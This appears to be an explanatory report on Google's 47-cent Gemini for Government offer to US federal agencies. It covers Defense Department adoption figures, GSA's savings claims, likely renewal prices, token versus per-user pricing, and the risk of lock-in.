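Google offers agencies two other discounts, which apply to separate purchases with their own terms. One averages 59% off a suite of security products and runs to December 31, 2026. The other is for Google Workspace, which has Gemini built into its email and documents. FedScoop reported at the launch that Gemini for Government would be limited to Google's cloud programs "for now", so an employee who wants help drafting inside Gmail or Google Docs needs a Workspace license. Khalsa gave the discounted price of the larger Workspace bundle as $257.40 a year, evidently per user.

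### Whether the package includes an API

An API (application programming interface) lets an agency's own software send requests directly to a model. An agency would need one to put Gemini inside a public website or case-management system, for example. The 47-cent price very probably does not cover API access, although neither Google nor GSA has publicly said so outright.

The best evidence that the package excludes API access is Google's description of it at launch. Dahut listed search, NotebookLM, agents, and image and video generation, then added that the package "also pairs with" Vertex AI, which agencies could use to adapt models or connect them to their own data. Vertex AI was Google's main route for developers who wanted API access, and a company would not usually say that a product pairs with something it already contains. Neither GSA's nor Carahsoft's list of contents includes an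 API.

Two details in Google's technical guidance could be misread as meaning that an agency's own programs can call Gemini for free. The guidance lists the generative AI service on Google's developer platform as one of the services Gemini for Government depends on, which the application needs to reach the models. It also gives administrators API commands for changing settings, but these only turn features on and off.

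The distinction affects what an agency can build for 47 cents. The package appears to cover agents that an employee makes in Agent Designer for colleagues to use. If the agency's developers build a similar agent on the developer platform and put it on a public website, Google would normally charge for each use. The 20% discount should apply to Gemini, since it is Google's own service, but perhaps not to Claude.

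### Gemini for Government Services

Google previewed Gemini for Government Services on October 20, 2026. Its name is almost the same as that of the 47-cent package, but no published information shows that the 47-cent price covers it. The product comes with ready-made "skills", which are sets of instructions for particular government tasks. Christopher Heines, a technology executive in Google's public-sector business, told MeriTalk that employees should not have to decide whether a job needs an agent, a skill or a connector. They describe what they want and Gemini picks the tools.

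Procurement staff can use the product to compare proposals with the solicitation and the FAR, find missing qualifications, evaluate proposals against standard criteria and draft documents to support the decision. It can also search statutes, regulations and an agency's internal policies. Google says its answers cite the page and paragraph they come from, so staff can check them. Checking is important because a missed requirement could give a losing bidder grounds for a protest.

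Other skills are for paperwork from the public. The product can sort pay stubs, tax forms and leases, check the arithmetic in them and rewrite regulatory language in plain English. It can also redact protected information from records before an agency releases them under the Freedom of Information Act. Early users include the Department of Health and Human Services and the state of Missouri.

Gemini for Government already has connectors, an agent builder and support for skills, so an agency could probably build simple versions of several of these tools itself. The new product would save the agency the work of designing and testing them. It also connects to regulatory sources such as the Federal Register, and to agents from contractors including Deloitte and Accenture Federal Services.

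Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop reported a price for the new product or a date for its general release. Google is also offering the preview to state and local governments, but only federal agencies can buy the 47-cent package, so Google would need different terms for at least some customers. GSA's price list of November 25, five weeks after the launch, includes Gemini for Government but not Gemini for Government Services. The product's security status is also unclear, because Google said in its press release that it "will meet" the highest standards required but did not name any authorization it already has.

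## How far the offer has been used and what it is said to save

The Defense Department is the largest known user of Gemini for Government. In December 2025 it gave about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to the product, and more than half of them have since tried the portal that carries it. Several other agencies use Gemini, but their user counts do not appear to be public. GSA's figures for orders and savings cover all of OneGov's AI offers, and no figure for Gemini's share seems to be public.

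### Use at the Defense Department

Gemini was the first commercial AI product on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, and the only one for almost nine months. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Only the portal's user counts from before that date can therefore be treated as counts of Gemini users.

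| Date | Number of people | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3 million | People with access |
| March 2026 | 1.2 million | People who had used GenAI.mil since its launch |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | People who had used it |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.7 million | People who had used it, now with ChatGPT and Grok |
| September 22, 2026 | About 500,000 | People who used it nearly every day |
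| September 24, 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

The March figure comes from TechBriefly's *Google to provide Gemini AI agents to 3 million DoD employees* (2026) and the June figure from DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Both seem to be running totals, so someone who tried the portal once in December still counts. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the two figures for September 22, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. By his numbers, 57% of the people with access had tried GenAI.mil and about 17% relied on it almost daily.

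The last figure doesn't fit with the others, because the portal can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed it to the Pentagon's top AI officer. Mazol may have quoted an old total, or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people. Either way, the weekly figure dates from after ChatGPT and Grok arrived, so it is weak evidence of how much people used Gemini.

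Some press reports made the growth look more dramatic than it was. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users, which is hard to believe because Mazol counted half a million near-daily users three months later. It also gave 80,000 as the number of GenAI.mil users at launch, but Mazol used that number for everyone in the department who was using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly through models the department had built itself.

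Early use was light on average. By March, staff had entered 40 million prompts and uploaded more than 4 million documents, TechBriefly reported. That is about 33 prompts per user in three months, or two to three a week, though a minority of users probably entered most of them. Only 26,000 people, about 2% of users, had completed AI training. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said in July that some Marines "just jump in and use it" while others were very hesitant, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. He thought training was the key to wider use.

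Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 AI agents with Gemini's Agent Designer in under five weeks and had run 1.1 million agent sessions by mid-April, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The average was about 11 sessions per agent. Many of the agents were probably experiments that their makers tried a few times and abandoned.

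Most of the known tasks are paperwork. Staff use Gemini to draft white papers and acquisition documents, prepare briefing materials and summarize long files, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026). They can also build agents that draft award submissions or list the action items from a meeting. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has also mentioned job descriptions and budgets as uses.

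### Which contract pays for GenAI.mil

It is unclear whether the Defense Department bought Gemini through the 47-cent offer. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) noted at the launch that few details of the implementation were available, and later reports disagree about the contract.

Michael tied GenAI.mil to the 47-cent price in an interview on launch day, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025). The summary is not entirely reliable, because it gives the price as 47 cents per user, which would come to $1.4 million for the department, whereas GSA's price is per agency. It also places the product on classified networks, although Google announced it for unclassified work. Khalsa's company sells the offer, and his August 2026 advertisement for it also uses GenAI.mil as an example.

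eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* instead traced GenAI.mil to a separate $200 million contract between the department and Google. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, announced that contract five weeks before GSA announced the 47-cent deal. The $200 million is a ceiling, so it shows the most the department could spend under the contract and not what it has paid for Gemini.

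Both accounts could be true. Google can match the promotional price on other government contracts, as Khalsa wrote in 2025, so the department may be paying 47 cents through its own contract. GenAI.mil also seems to include more than the 47-cent package, because Clark listed API access among the platform's features and the package very probably excludes that. Most likely, the department gets the main application at the promotional price and pays for some other services separately, but neither side has published the order.

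### Use at other agencies

A Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spokesperson confirmed in March 2026 that staff can use Gemini, when the department removed Anthropic's Claude on President Trump's orders, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. HHS is also an early user of Gemini for Government Services, but MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) gives no user count and names no contract. HHS may well have used the 47-cent offer for the main application, but the public evidence shows only that Gemini was available to its staff.

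One HHS employee could also be counted in several suppliers' figures, since for a time the same person might have had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. HHS gave ChatGPT to all its employees in September 2025, and an OpenAI executive said HHS was the first agency to use the company's $1 offer, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out ChatGPT across the department*. HHS's inventory of its AI uses for 2025 covers every kind of AI, not just chatbots. More than half of the uses listed were pilots or not yet in operation, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*.

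The evidence about NASA is weaker. Karen Dahut of Google said in October that Gemini had "powered flight readiness and astronaut safety" for Artemis II, NASA's crewed mission around the Moon, FedScoop reported. She didn't say what Gemini did, how many people used it or how NASA bought it. Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, has called OneGov "tremendous" for proving value, but he was speaking about the programme as a whole. Even together, the two remarks don't show that NASA bought Gemini for 47 cents.

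America.gov, the portal that uses Gemini and Grok, differs from the other customers because its users are members of the public. Dahut said Gemini was helping "more than 100 million people" reach public resources through it. The portal was three weeks old at the time, so the figure was more likely Google's expected audience than a count of visitors. The 47-cent offer probably doesn't cover the portal, because a public website needs API access. No report names the contract that covers the portal.

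The Transportation Department chose Google Workspace, which includes Gemini in email and documents, for more than 70,000 employees. FedScoop reported that the five-year contract is worth $89 million. This is not a sale of Gemini for Government, but it shows that a department has agreed to pay about $254 per employee per year for a Google product that includes AI.

### GSA's figures for all OneGov AI deals

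GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers. FedScoop reported that these orders had given about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. In September GSA put the number at about 3.5 million federal employees. Both figures count everyone with access, whether or not they have used the tools.

The Defense Department probably accounts for most of the 3.4 million people GSA counted. The federal government employs only about two million civilians outside the Postal Service, so GSA could hardly have reached 3.4 million different people without including the military. If GSA counted all 3 million people on GenAI.mil, only about 400,000 were left for every other agency and every other AI supplier, and OneGov's reach among civilian agencies would be much smaller than the total suggests. That would also be evidence that GSA regards GenAI.mil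 as a OneGov purchase. GSA may instead have added up the accounts from each deal and counted some people two or three times.

Suppliers also blur the difference between access and use. In August an OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had more than 1 million users across federal, state and local government. A month later the company said more than 1 million government employees "have access" to ChatGPT, FedScoop reported. OpenAI may have been describing the same people both times.

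GSA's savings figures have risen steadily:

| Date in 2026 | Savings from all of OneGov | Savings from AI offers |
|---|---|---|
| August | $1.62 billion | $1.4 billion |
| September | Nearly $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| October | More than $1.8 billion | About $1.6 billion |

The August figures are from GovExec's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* and the October ones from ExecutiveGov (2026). AI offers account for more than 80% of the total in both. FedScoop's report on the November extension of Google's deal repeated the September figures and gave no separate number for Gemini.

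### Testing the $1.4 billion

GSA's AI savings must be almost entirely money that agencies in theory might have spent but didn't. If all 120 orders were for offers priced at $1 or less, the agencies paid no more than $120 in total. To reach $1.4 billion in savings, GSA had to assume a normal price for the products and a number of people or agencies that would have paid it. News reports of the figure don't give either assumption.

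Dividing $1.4 billion by 3.5 million people gives $400 per person. That is near the top of the $240 to $420 per user per year that Ask Sage, a rival company, cited for commercial AI platforms. GSA may simply have applied something close to a full commercial price to everyone with access. It could also have used a lower price and counted people with two products twice.

Other published prices are much lower. OpenAI's license fee for government users was $15 a month, or $180 a year, before the company waived it in its September deal, though that fee may not have included all usage. The larger Workspace bundle costs $257.40 a year, about what the Transportation Department's contract works out to. It includes email, documents and storage as well as Gemini, but not the full Gemini for Government package. An agency that bargained for AI tools for its whole staff would probably have paid well under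 $400 per person.

The savings depend even more on the number of people counted than on the price. An agency paying $20 or $30 a month for each account would have had good reason not to buy accounts for staff who never used them. The table below applies three yearly prices to GSA's figure of 3.5 million people, and then to smaller groups based on the shares of staff who used GenAI.mil. Usage at other agencies may be higher or lower.

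| Yearly price per person | Everyone with access (3.5 million) | People who have tried it (57%) | Near-daily users (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $630 million | $357 million | $105 million |
| $240 | $840 million | $476 million | $140 million |
| $420 | $1.47 billion | $833 million | $245 million |

Only the highest price combined with the broadest group produces a figure like GSA's. The lowest estimate is about a fourteenth of the highest, though none of these assumptions is absurd. A per-person price also doesn't suit every product. Fortune (2025) pointed out that savings on xAI's 42-cent offer were hard to calculate because xAI normally charges for the amount of text its model produces.

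Even a well-founded estimate of this kind would not represent a cut in spending. At $400 a head, the Defense Department's 3 million people would account for $1.2 billion of savings. But only about 80,000 people there used generative AI before GenAI.mil, and the department was not already spending $1.2 billion on chatbots. It did benefit by gaining a new tool at almost no cost.

An agency cuts its spending only if Gemini replaces something it already pays for. If an agency cancelled a $2 million document search contract because Gemini could do the same job, it would have $2 million less to pay the next year. GSA has estimated that OneGov can save agencies 70% to 90% on tools they already use, which is much closer to a budget saving of this kind. Agencies that had no AI suite before 2025 had no comparable spending to cut, and they may have spent more overall because they still had to pay for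 security reviews, staff time and any extra cloud services.

GSA has argued that its total may be too low. Smeltzer said it might miss agencies that used OneGov prices to bargain on their own contracts, and GovExec gave the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services as an example of an agency that had negotiated further technology discounts. She is probably right that GSA misses some purchases, but if the price it assumes for each purchase is too high, adding the missing ones would make the total more complete without making it more accurate. Neither GovExec nor FedScoop mentions an outside check of GSA's method.

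The figure will become harder to interpret as suppliers move to discounts on usage. Anthropic has estimated that its new 40% discount will save the government $1 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). To save that much, agencies would have to use $2.5 billion of Claude at list price and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion. Under the old $1 offers, agencies could report large savings while spending almost nothing. If GSA also measures the new discounts against list prices, its reported savings will grow whenever agencies spend more on AI.

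### Claims about time saved

Hours saved would better measure what agencies get from Gemini, but so far the evidence is mainly officials' estimates. Michael said in June that staff could prepare reports to Congress in five hours instead of 200 by loading the source documents into the AI and having it write a draft. The Next Web reported the claim but noted that the Pentagon had not published error rates or any assessment of the quality of GenAI.mil's output. It is also unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft, which could take a long time.

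At Google's October event, GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, said the agency was "at the doorstep" of being able to say it had saved a million hours of work in its first year under his leadership. That is about 480 years of full-time work for one employee. Forst did not explain how GSA had counted the hours, and he attributed them to "the things that we're doing", not to Gemini or AI.

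## What agencies may pay when the 47-cent price ends

Google has not published a price for Gemini for Government after the 47-cent offer. *Google Cloud Gemini for Government Promotional Offer for U.S. Federal*, from the reseller Carahsoft, contains the only public renewal term, which is that customers "must renew at a per user price". It gives no amount. The term appears in an answer about adding licenses after the promotion, and presumably means that agencies must pay per user if they keep the product, not that they must keep it. GSA's only public hint is Birgit Smeltzer's remark in August 2026 that OneGov prices will "eventually increase".

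### Clues to the renewal price

Carahsoft's sentence may be out of date, since it dates from when the offer was due to end on September 30, 2026. GSA has since moved two of Google's rivals to token pricing, which bills for the amount of text a model reads and writes. USAi, GSA's own AI platform for agencies, was free until September 2026 and now costs a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. GSA did not publish the amounts. Google could still charge per user, but charging for usage, or a mix of the two, now looks at least as likely.

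If Google charges per user, its discounted Workspace prices are the nearest guide. The larger bundle costs $257.40 a year, or $21.45 a month. Khalsa wrote in August that a cheaper bundle for frontline workers costs $176.64 a year, or $14.72 a month. Ask Sage's figure for commercial AI platforms was $20 to $35 a month. A renewal price of $15 to $35 a month therefore seems plausible, though this is a guess based on other products.

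A small agency could pay much more if it had to renew all 1,000 licenses in the standard package instead of licensing just its own staff. At $15 per license a month, a commission with 300 employees would pay $180,000 a year for the full package, or $54,000 for its staff alone.

The timing is also awkward, because February 28 falls five months into the federal fiscal year. If an agency's 47-cent price ends that day, rather than twelve months after its order, the agency has to pay for the remaining seven months from a budget it drew up much earlier. For 10,000 people at $15 a month, that comes to $1.05 million.

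### What rival suppliers offer

GSA lists Google's offer beside four others from AI companies. One of these companies, Perplexity, sells a research tool that answers questions with citations. Exact dates in the table come from GSA's August listing or the deal announcements.

| Supplier | Price | Ends | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 | Federal |
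| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 14, 2027 | Federal |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 31, 2027 | Federal |
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens | December 31, 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Anthropic | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |

All three flat prices end within about a month of one another. An agency that switched from Gemini to Grok or Perplexity to keep a nominal price would gain only a few weeks, unless those dates are just deadlines for ordering. In August, GSA was listing Microsoft's Copilot assistant as free for the first year, with a multi-year discount on a package of Copilot and Microsoft's office software. Unlike Google's offer, this gives buyers some idea of the later price at the start.

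OpenAI's deal began on October 1, 2026. It has no minimum commitment and waives the usual $15 monthly license fee, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic's deal has no minimum either. It covers API access as well as the Claude products for businesses and government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

An agency can pay more for a model from the supplier with the bigger discount. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input (the text the model reads) and $40 per million tokens of output (the text it writes), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The 40% discount lowers those prices to $4.80 and $24. OpenAI's most expensive general chat model, GPT-6 Pro, has list prices of $10 and $50, and OpenAI charges 10% more in a FedRAMP-authorized environment. After the 50% discount, an agency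 pays $5.50 and $27.50, more than for Claude. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-6 model costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Pro, so an agency's choice of model can affect what it pays more than the discount GSA negotiated.

A percentage discount also leaves the agency exposed to changes in the list price. GSA described OpenAI's offer as more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing", but the announcement fixes only the percentage. List prices can fall, as Anthropic's did from the $10 and $50 it charged for the previous version of Fable. They can also rise. Google charged half price for Gemini 4 Argon until November 30, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. On December 1 the price doubled, from $2 to $4 for input and from $10 to $20 for output. Several of the lighter Flash models will double in price on January 1. Both increases fall within the period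 of the extension and don't affect an agency's 47-cent bill. But with the same percentage discount off Google's list prices, an agency would pay more for these models in March than in November.

### Who pays for heavy use

Every request uses some of the supplier's computing power, and the product's pricing determines who pays when employees make more requests than expected.

With a flat price, the supplier bears the cost of heavy use. It can protect itself by limiting use. For example, OpenAI's old $1 offer included only 60 days of unlimited access to its advanced models. Carahsoft's guide lists no such limit for Gemini.

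With a per-user price, the supplier loses money on people who use the product constantly, and the agency loses money on people who never open it. If an agency paid $15 a month for everyone and only 17% used the product nearly every day, as on GenAI.mil, it would effectively pay $88 a month for each near-daily user. It could buy fewer accounts, but then it would have to decide in advance who needs one.

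Under token pricing, an agency pays nothing for idle accounts but pays for all heavy use. Suppliers have a clear reason to prefer this as their products do more work per request. Gartner's *Legal AI Vendors Are Shifting to Consumption-Based Pricing Models* (2026) describes the same change in software for corporate lawyers, where suppliers are combining license fees with usage charges as their tools use more computing power. OpenAI's normal government terms seem to have combined the two as well, with the $15 fee on top of usage charges.

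### A worked example for 10,000 people

At Google's current price, an agency that gives an AI tool to 10,000 employees pays 47 cents. At $15 per user per month, the OpenAI fee that agencies no longer pay, it would pay $1.8 million a year. The $15 is only a point of comparison, and it is probably low for a product with unlimited use because OpenAI charged for usage separately.

The token bill depends on how much text the employees and the models exchange. Assume that an ordinary question involves 3,000 tokens of input, enough for a few pages of a document, and 1,000 tokens of output. The output includes the reasoning a model does before it answers, which Google bills as output. For OpenAI's GPT-6, at $2 and $10 per million tokens, the calculation is:

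(3,000 × $2 + 1,000 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.016

The 10% FedRAMP surcharge raises this to $0.0176 and the 50% discount cuts it to $0.0088, or slightly less than a cent.

The example uses three levels of use:

- **Light:** every employee asks three questions a week for 50 weeks. That is close to the average on GenAI.mil in its first three months.
- **Heavy:** every employee gives an AI agent ten tasks on each of 250 working days, and each task uses 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary question. McKinsey, a consulting firm, has estimated that agents routinely use five to 30 times as many tokens as a simple query, according to Zee News' *McKinsey flags looming AI spending surge for US agencies*.
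- **Mixed:** 17% of employees are heavy users and the rest are light users.

| Way of paying | Light use, per year | Mixed use, per year | Heavy use, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price | $0.47 | $0.47 | $0.47 |
| $15 per user per month | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Tokens: OpenAI's GPT-6, 50% off | $13,200 | $1.1 million | $6.6 million |
| Tokens: Gemini 4 Argon, 20% off | $38,400 | $3.3 million | $19.2 million |
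| Tokens: Claude Fable 5.2, 40% off | $57,600 | $4.9 million | $28.8 million |

The Gemini row is hypothetical, because Google has announced no token price for the Gemini for Government application. It applies the existing 20% cloud discount to Google's December list price for its worldwide network. Google charges about 10% more for many models when it has to process requests in a particular region, as some agencies require. The table doesn't show which model is the best value, because the models differ in ability and would use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

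For light use, token pricing is much cheaper than any likely per-user price. With GPT-6, an employee would have to ask about 82 questions every working day before the tokens cost more than $15 a month. If an agent task uses 30 times as many tokens as a question, three tasks a day are enough to pass $15 with GPT-6, and about one a day is enough with Gemini 4 Argon.

In the mixed case, the 1,700 heavy users account for 99% of the bill. The bill is 86 times as large as with light use, but an agency that tracked only its number of active users would hardly notice the change.

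These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, particularly for agents. If an agent task used only five times as many tokens as a question, the heavy GPT-6 bill would fall from $6.6 million to $1.1 million. OpenAI also bills repeated input at a tenth of the normal rate when the model can reuse earlier work, which could cut the cost in this example by up to about a third. But a web search adds one cent at list price, more than the discounted price of the question itself.

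### The case for and against token pricing

Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long acquisition. Now that they are using it in regular operations, she said, paying by consumption is "the next logical step". When GSA announced the Anthropic deal in October, it said that token pricing "scales with actual use". The worked example supports GSA's view for an agency whose staff ask a few questions a week. That agency would pay a few thousand dollars, or tens of thousands, and nothing for idle accounts.

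The main objection is that agencies can't tell in advance what they will owe. Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, argues that suppliers are unclear about how they count and bill tokens, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few "power users" can drive a disproportionate share of costs, as they do in the mixed case above.

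Gartner's complaint about transparency is only partly right for OpenAI, which publishes its rates and the formula for combining them. But buyers can't easily predict how many tokens they will use. OpenAI notes that asking a model to reason harder doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens it uses. Two employees could type the same question and incur quite different charges without knowing why.

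Other buyers report the same difficulty. IDC (2026), a market research firm, surveyed more than 1,400 technology managers in May and found that trouble budgeting for token-based prices was the biggest barrier they faced in judging AI suppliers' pricing. The size of the overruns is less clear. McKinsey found that 93% of 120 companies had exceeded their planned AI budgets, but Zee News, which reported the finding, did not say by how much. In a separate IDC survey of organizations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa, 61% had overspent their 2025 budgets for AI in the cloud, and 83% of those overruns were below 15%. A jump from the light case to the mixed one would be a more serious problem than a 10% overrun.

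Falling AI prices may not keep agencies' bills down. McKinsey estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about tenfold a year, while companies' total bills have kept rising because they use so much more. Gartner has put the annual growth in tokens used worldwide at 500% to 600%, CIO Dive reported. Agencies would avoid rising bills only if they kept doing the same things with AI, and both GSA and the suppliers are encouraging them to do more.

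AI costs were already unpredictable before vendors charged by the token. GAO, the congressional audit office, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four departments and agencies and listed pricing and overall cost among six main challenges, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. A fixed fee can still be too high, and one of GAO's examples was a proposed license for AI in an Army vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Officials on another Army project warned that agencies often underestimate the continuing cost of the infrastructure AI needs.

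### Limits on use and the forecast of a slowdown

An agency can make its token bill predictable by capping it, and OpenAI's deal includes spending controls and usage estimates. CIO Dive reported that buyers can also negotiate token prices that stay fixed for the contract, or limits that slow the service or require approval once spending reaches a set level. Federal agencies need such limits more than companies do because the law forbids them to spend more than Congress has appropriated.

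With a cap, the tool may stop working when someone needs it. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said in November that companies that once encouraged all their staff to use AI had begun to cap daily tokens, and that the same was now happening in government. He expects federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as trial prices end, ExecutiveGov reported. Thomas was speaking at a conference, and his forecast is an informed official's view rather than a GAO audit finding.

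His forecast is plausible for agents and less so for ordinary chat. At the prices in the worked example, an agency would save very little by rationing simple questions. A cautious budget office might do it anyway, because it can't know beforehand how much its staff will use chat. Capping the use of agents is much easier to justify, but agents are also the part of the product that Google and its rivals are promoting hardest.

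Thomas suggested ways to spend less without cutting useful work. An agency can check for agents that have lost the information they need and restart them, so they stop wasting tokens. It can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Many of the good ones come from foreign developers, which restricts their use in government, though Thomas said US companies were releasing more of them. Using the cheapest model that does each job well, as McKinsey recommends, would probably help more agencies sooner. In the worked example, moving ordinary questions from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-6 would cut their cost by 80%.

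### Paying for results

Some critics think agencies should not pay by the token. Savan Kong, a former customer experience officer at the Defense Department, argued in FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results* that a token contract pays the supplier more when a model gives longer answers or an agent repeats steps, whether or not the work is any good. He noted that tokens cost the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and cited a CNN report about a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US personnel were preparing to board the ship before officials looked closely at the claim.

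Kong also argued that token pricing goes against federal policy. Executive Order 14402, issued in April 2026, makes fixed-price contracts with performance-based considerations the "default and preferred method of procurement". This part of his case is weaker, because the order requires written justification for large cost-reimbursement contracts, in which the government pays back a contractor's expenses. A token contract isn't obviously one of these, since it fixes the price per token, though not the total. Token pricing does, however, fit poorly with the order's call for clearly defined outcomes.

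Kong acknowledged that paying for results also has problems. Someone has to define the result, and a bad definition creates bad incentives. If the Air Force paid for each aircraft part that a model flagged as likely to fail, the supplier would gain by flagging good parts. The supplier also can't be trusted to measure its own success, and improvements in maintenance may take months to appear, while the supplier bills every month. Kong had found no agreement that bases the price of model access on results. The closest example he gave was a Pentagon pilot, begun in September, that pays AI vendors only for the costs they eliminate.

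He proposed starting where results are easy to count, such as aircraft readiness, repair times and backorders for spare parts, and having them measured independently. That seems sensible, but it would not work for most of what Gemini for Government does. The results of summarizing a policy manual or drafting a job description, for example, are hard to count. Justin Herman of Cognition, an AI coding company, similarly argued for fixed prices tied to outcomes, saying that contracts based only on consumption tend to increase it. Coding is one of the easier kinds of AI work to price that way.

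Two McKinsey partners, Gayatri Shenai and Gretchen Berlin, suggested a compromise in FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase*. An agency would keep paying for usage but would record which programme each AI request served and work out the AI cost of each benefits claim or records request. A bigger bill might be good news if the agency was handling more claims for the money. McKinsey advises agencies on this kind of work, so it has an interest in recommending it. But the records would be useful under any pricing method, and an agency could start keeping them while Gemini still costs 47 cents, so that it had its own figures for light and heavy use before Google named a price.

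### Possible reasons for the short extension

Any account of why Google and GSA chose February 28 is inference.

**Google and GSA may still be negotiating.** Anthropic's one-month extension is a precedent, because GSA announced the company's new token deal on October 27, four days before the extension ran out. Google's first extension, of 46 days, looked similar but ended without a new deal. If Google and GSA were negotiating in November, extending the deal by another 105 days suggests that they were not close to an agreement.

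**Google may be preparing a different offer.** It opened its October preview of Gemini for Government Services to state and local governments, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's new deals also cover. A Google deal that included both this product and Gemini for Government would resemble those deals, and it would take longer to price than a simple renewal. The evidence is thin, because Google could have launched the new product without considering OneGov.

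**Google may want to keep its users while it decides what to charge.** An agency that lost the 47-cent price in November could have turned to ChatGPT, which now has no license fee and no minimum. A per-user price for Gemini would have looked expensive by comparison, especially to an agency with many occasional users. The extension postpones that comparison and affects each side's bargaining power at renewal.

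Keeping those users may cost Google very little. In the light case above, 10,000 employees would use about $14,000 worth of Gemini 4 Argon at list price over 105 days, and Google's own costs are presumably lower. If they were all heavy users, they would use about $6.9 million worth. Google can see how much agencies use the product, so it knows far better than outsiders what another extension would cost.

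## Whether a near-free price makes agencies dependent on Google

The 47-cent price has probably made agencies more dependent on AI tools in general than on Google. Several rivals sell similar tools through OneGov, and only about one in six people at the Defense Department, the largest known user, uses its AI portal nearly every day. The risk of depending on Google is higher in offices where staff have built their routines and their own agents around Gemini.

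Critics of the offer worry about lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when the price rises. Nicolas Chaillan of Ask Sage, the company that protested against the OneGov offers, called them "100% designed to get people locked in".

The argument for dependence is that an agency has little reason to compare AI suites when each costs a dollar or less. If testing three suites took 200 staff hours at $60 an hour, the agency would spend $12,000 to choose between prices that differ by pennies, and the ordering rules don't require such a test. Employees then get used to the product the agency gave them, load files into it and build agents with it. By the time the supplier charges full price, moving that work to another product may cost more than paying it.

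### When it pays to stay

In money terms, an agency does better to stay with Google as long as

(G − R) × n < S

where G is Google's yearly price after the promotion, R is a rival's yearly price for a comparable product, n is the number of years the agency plans ahead and S is the one-time cost of switching. A simpler version of the condition is that a customer stays while the price increase is below the switching cost. But the increase from 47 cents matters less than the gap between Google and its rivals, because an agency can't keep a nominal price for long by leaving. If every supplier charges $15 a month, the agency has become dependent on AI but not on Google.

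The table estimates S for a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees. The shares of near-daily and occasional users match those on the Defense Department's GenAI.mil. The other figures, including staff time at $60 an hour, are illustrative.

| Cost of switching | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining near-daily users | 1,700 people, 10 hours each | $1,020,000 |
| Retraining occasional users | 4,000 people, 1 hour each | $240,000 |
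| Rebuilding useful agents | 200 agents, 20 hours each | $240,000 |
| Security review, setup and moving files | Fixed sum | $300,000 |
| Total | | $1,800,000 |

If this agency looks only one year ahead, Google can charge it up to $1.8 million more than a rival would before the agency leaves. If it looks three years ahead, that limit falls to $600,000 a year, or $5 per employee per month.

Suppose Google asks for $15 per user per month, or $1.8 million a year, and OpenAI's GPT-6 could do the same work for $1.1 million, the estimate for mixed use at OneGov's discounted token price. Switching would save the agency $700,000 a year. That is less than the cost of moving, but the savings would reach $2.1 million over three years, $300,000 more than the move cost. A budget office that plans one year at a time would stay with the more expensive product.

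An agency whose staff ask only a few questions a week is in a much stronger position. If it spent an hour retraining each of its 10,000 employees and had no agents to rebuild, switching would cost $900,000. Its token bill with GPT-6 would be about $13,000 a year, so it would recover that $900,000 in about six months.

Most of the switching cost in the table is staff time, which doesn't appear in a software budget. The people who approve the renewal may therefore underestimate the cost of leaving, while the employees who would have to relearn their tools are well aware of it.

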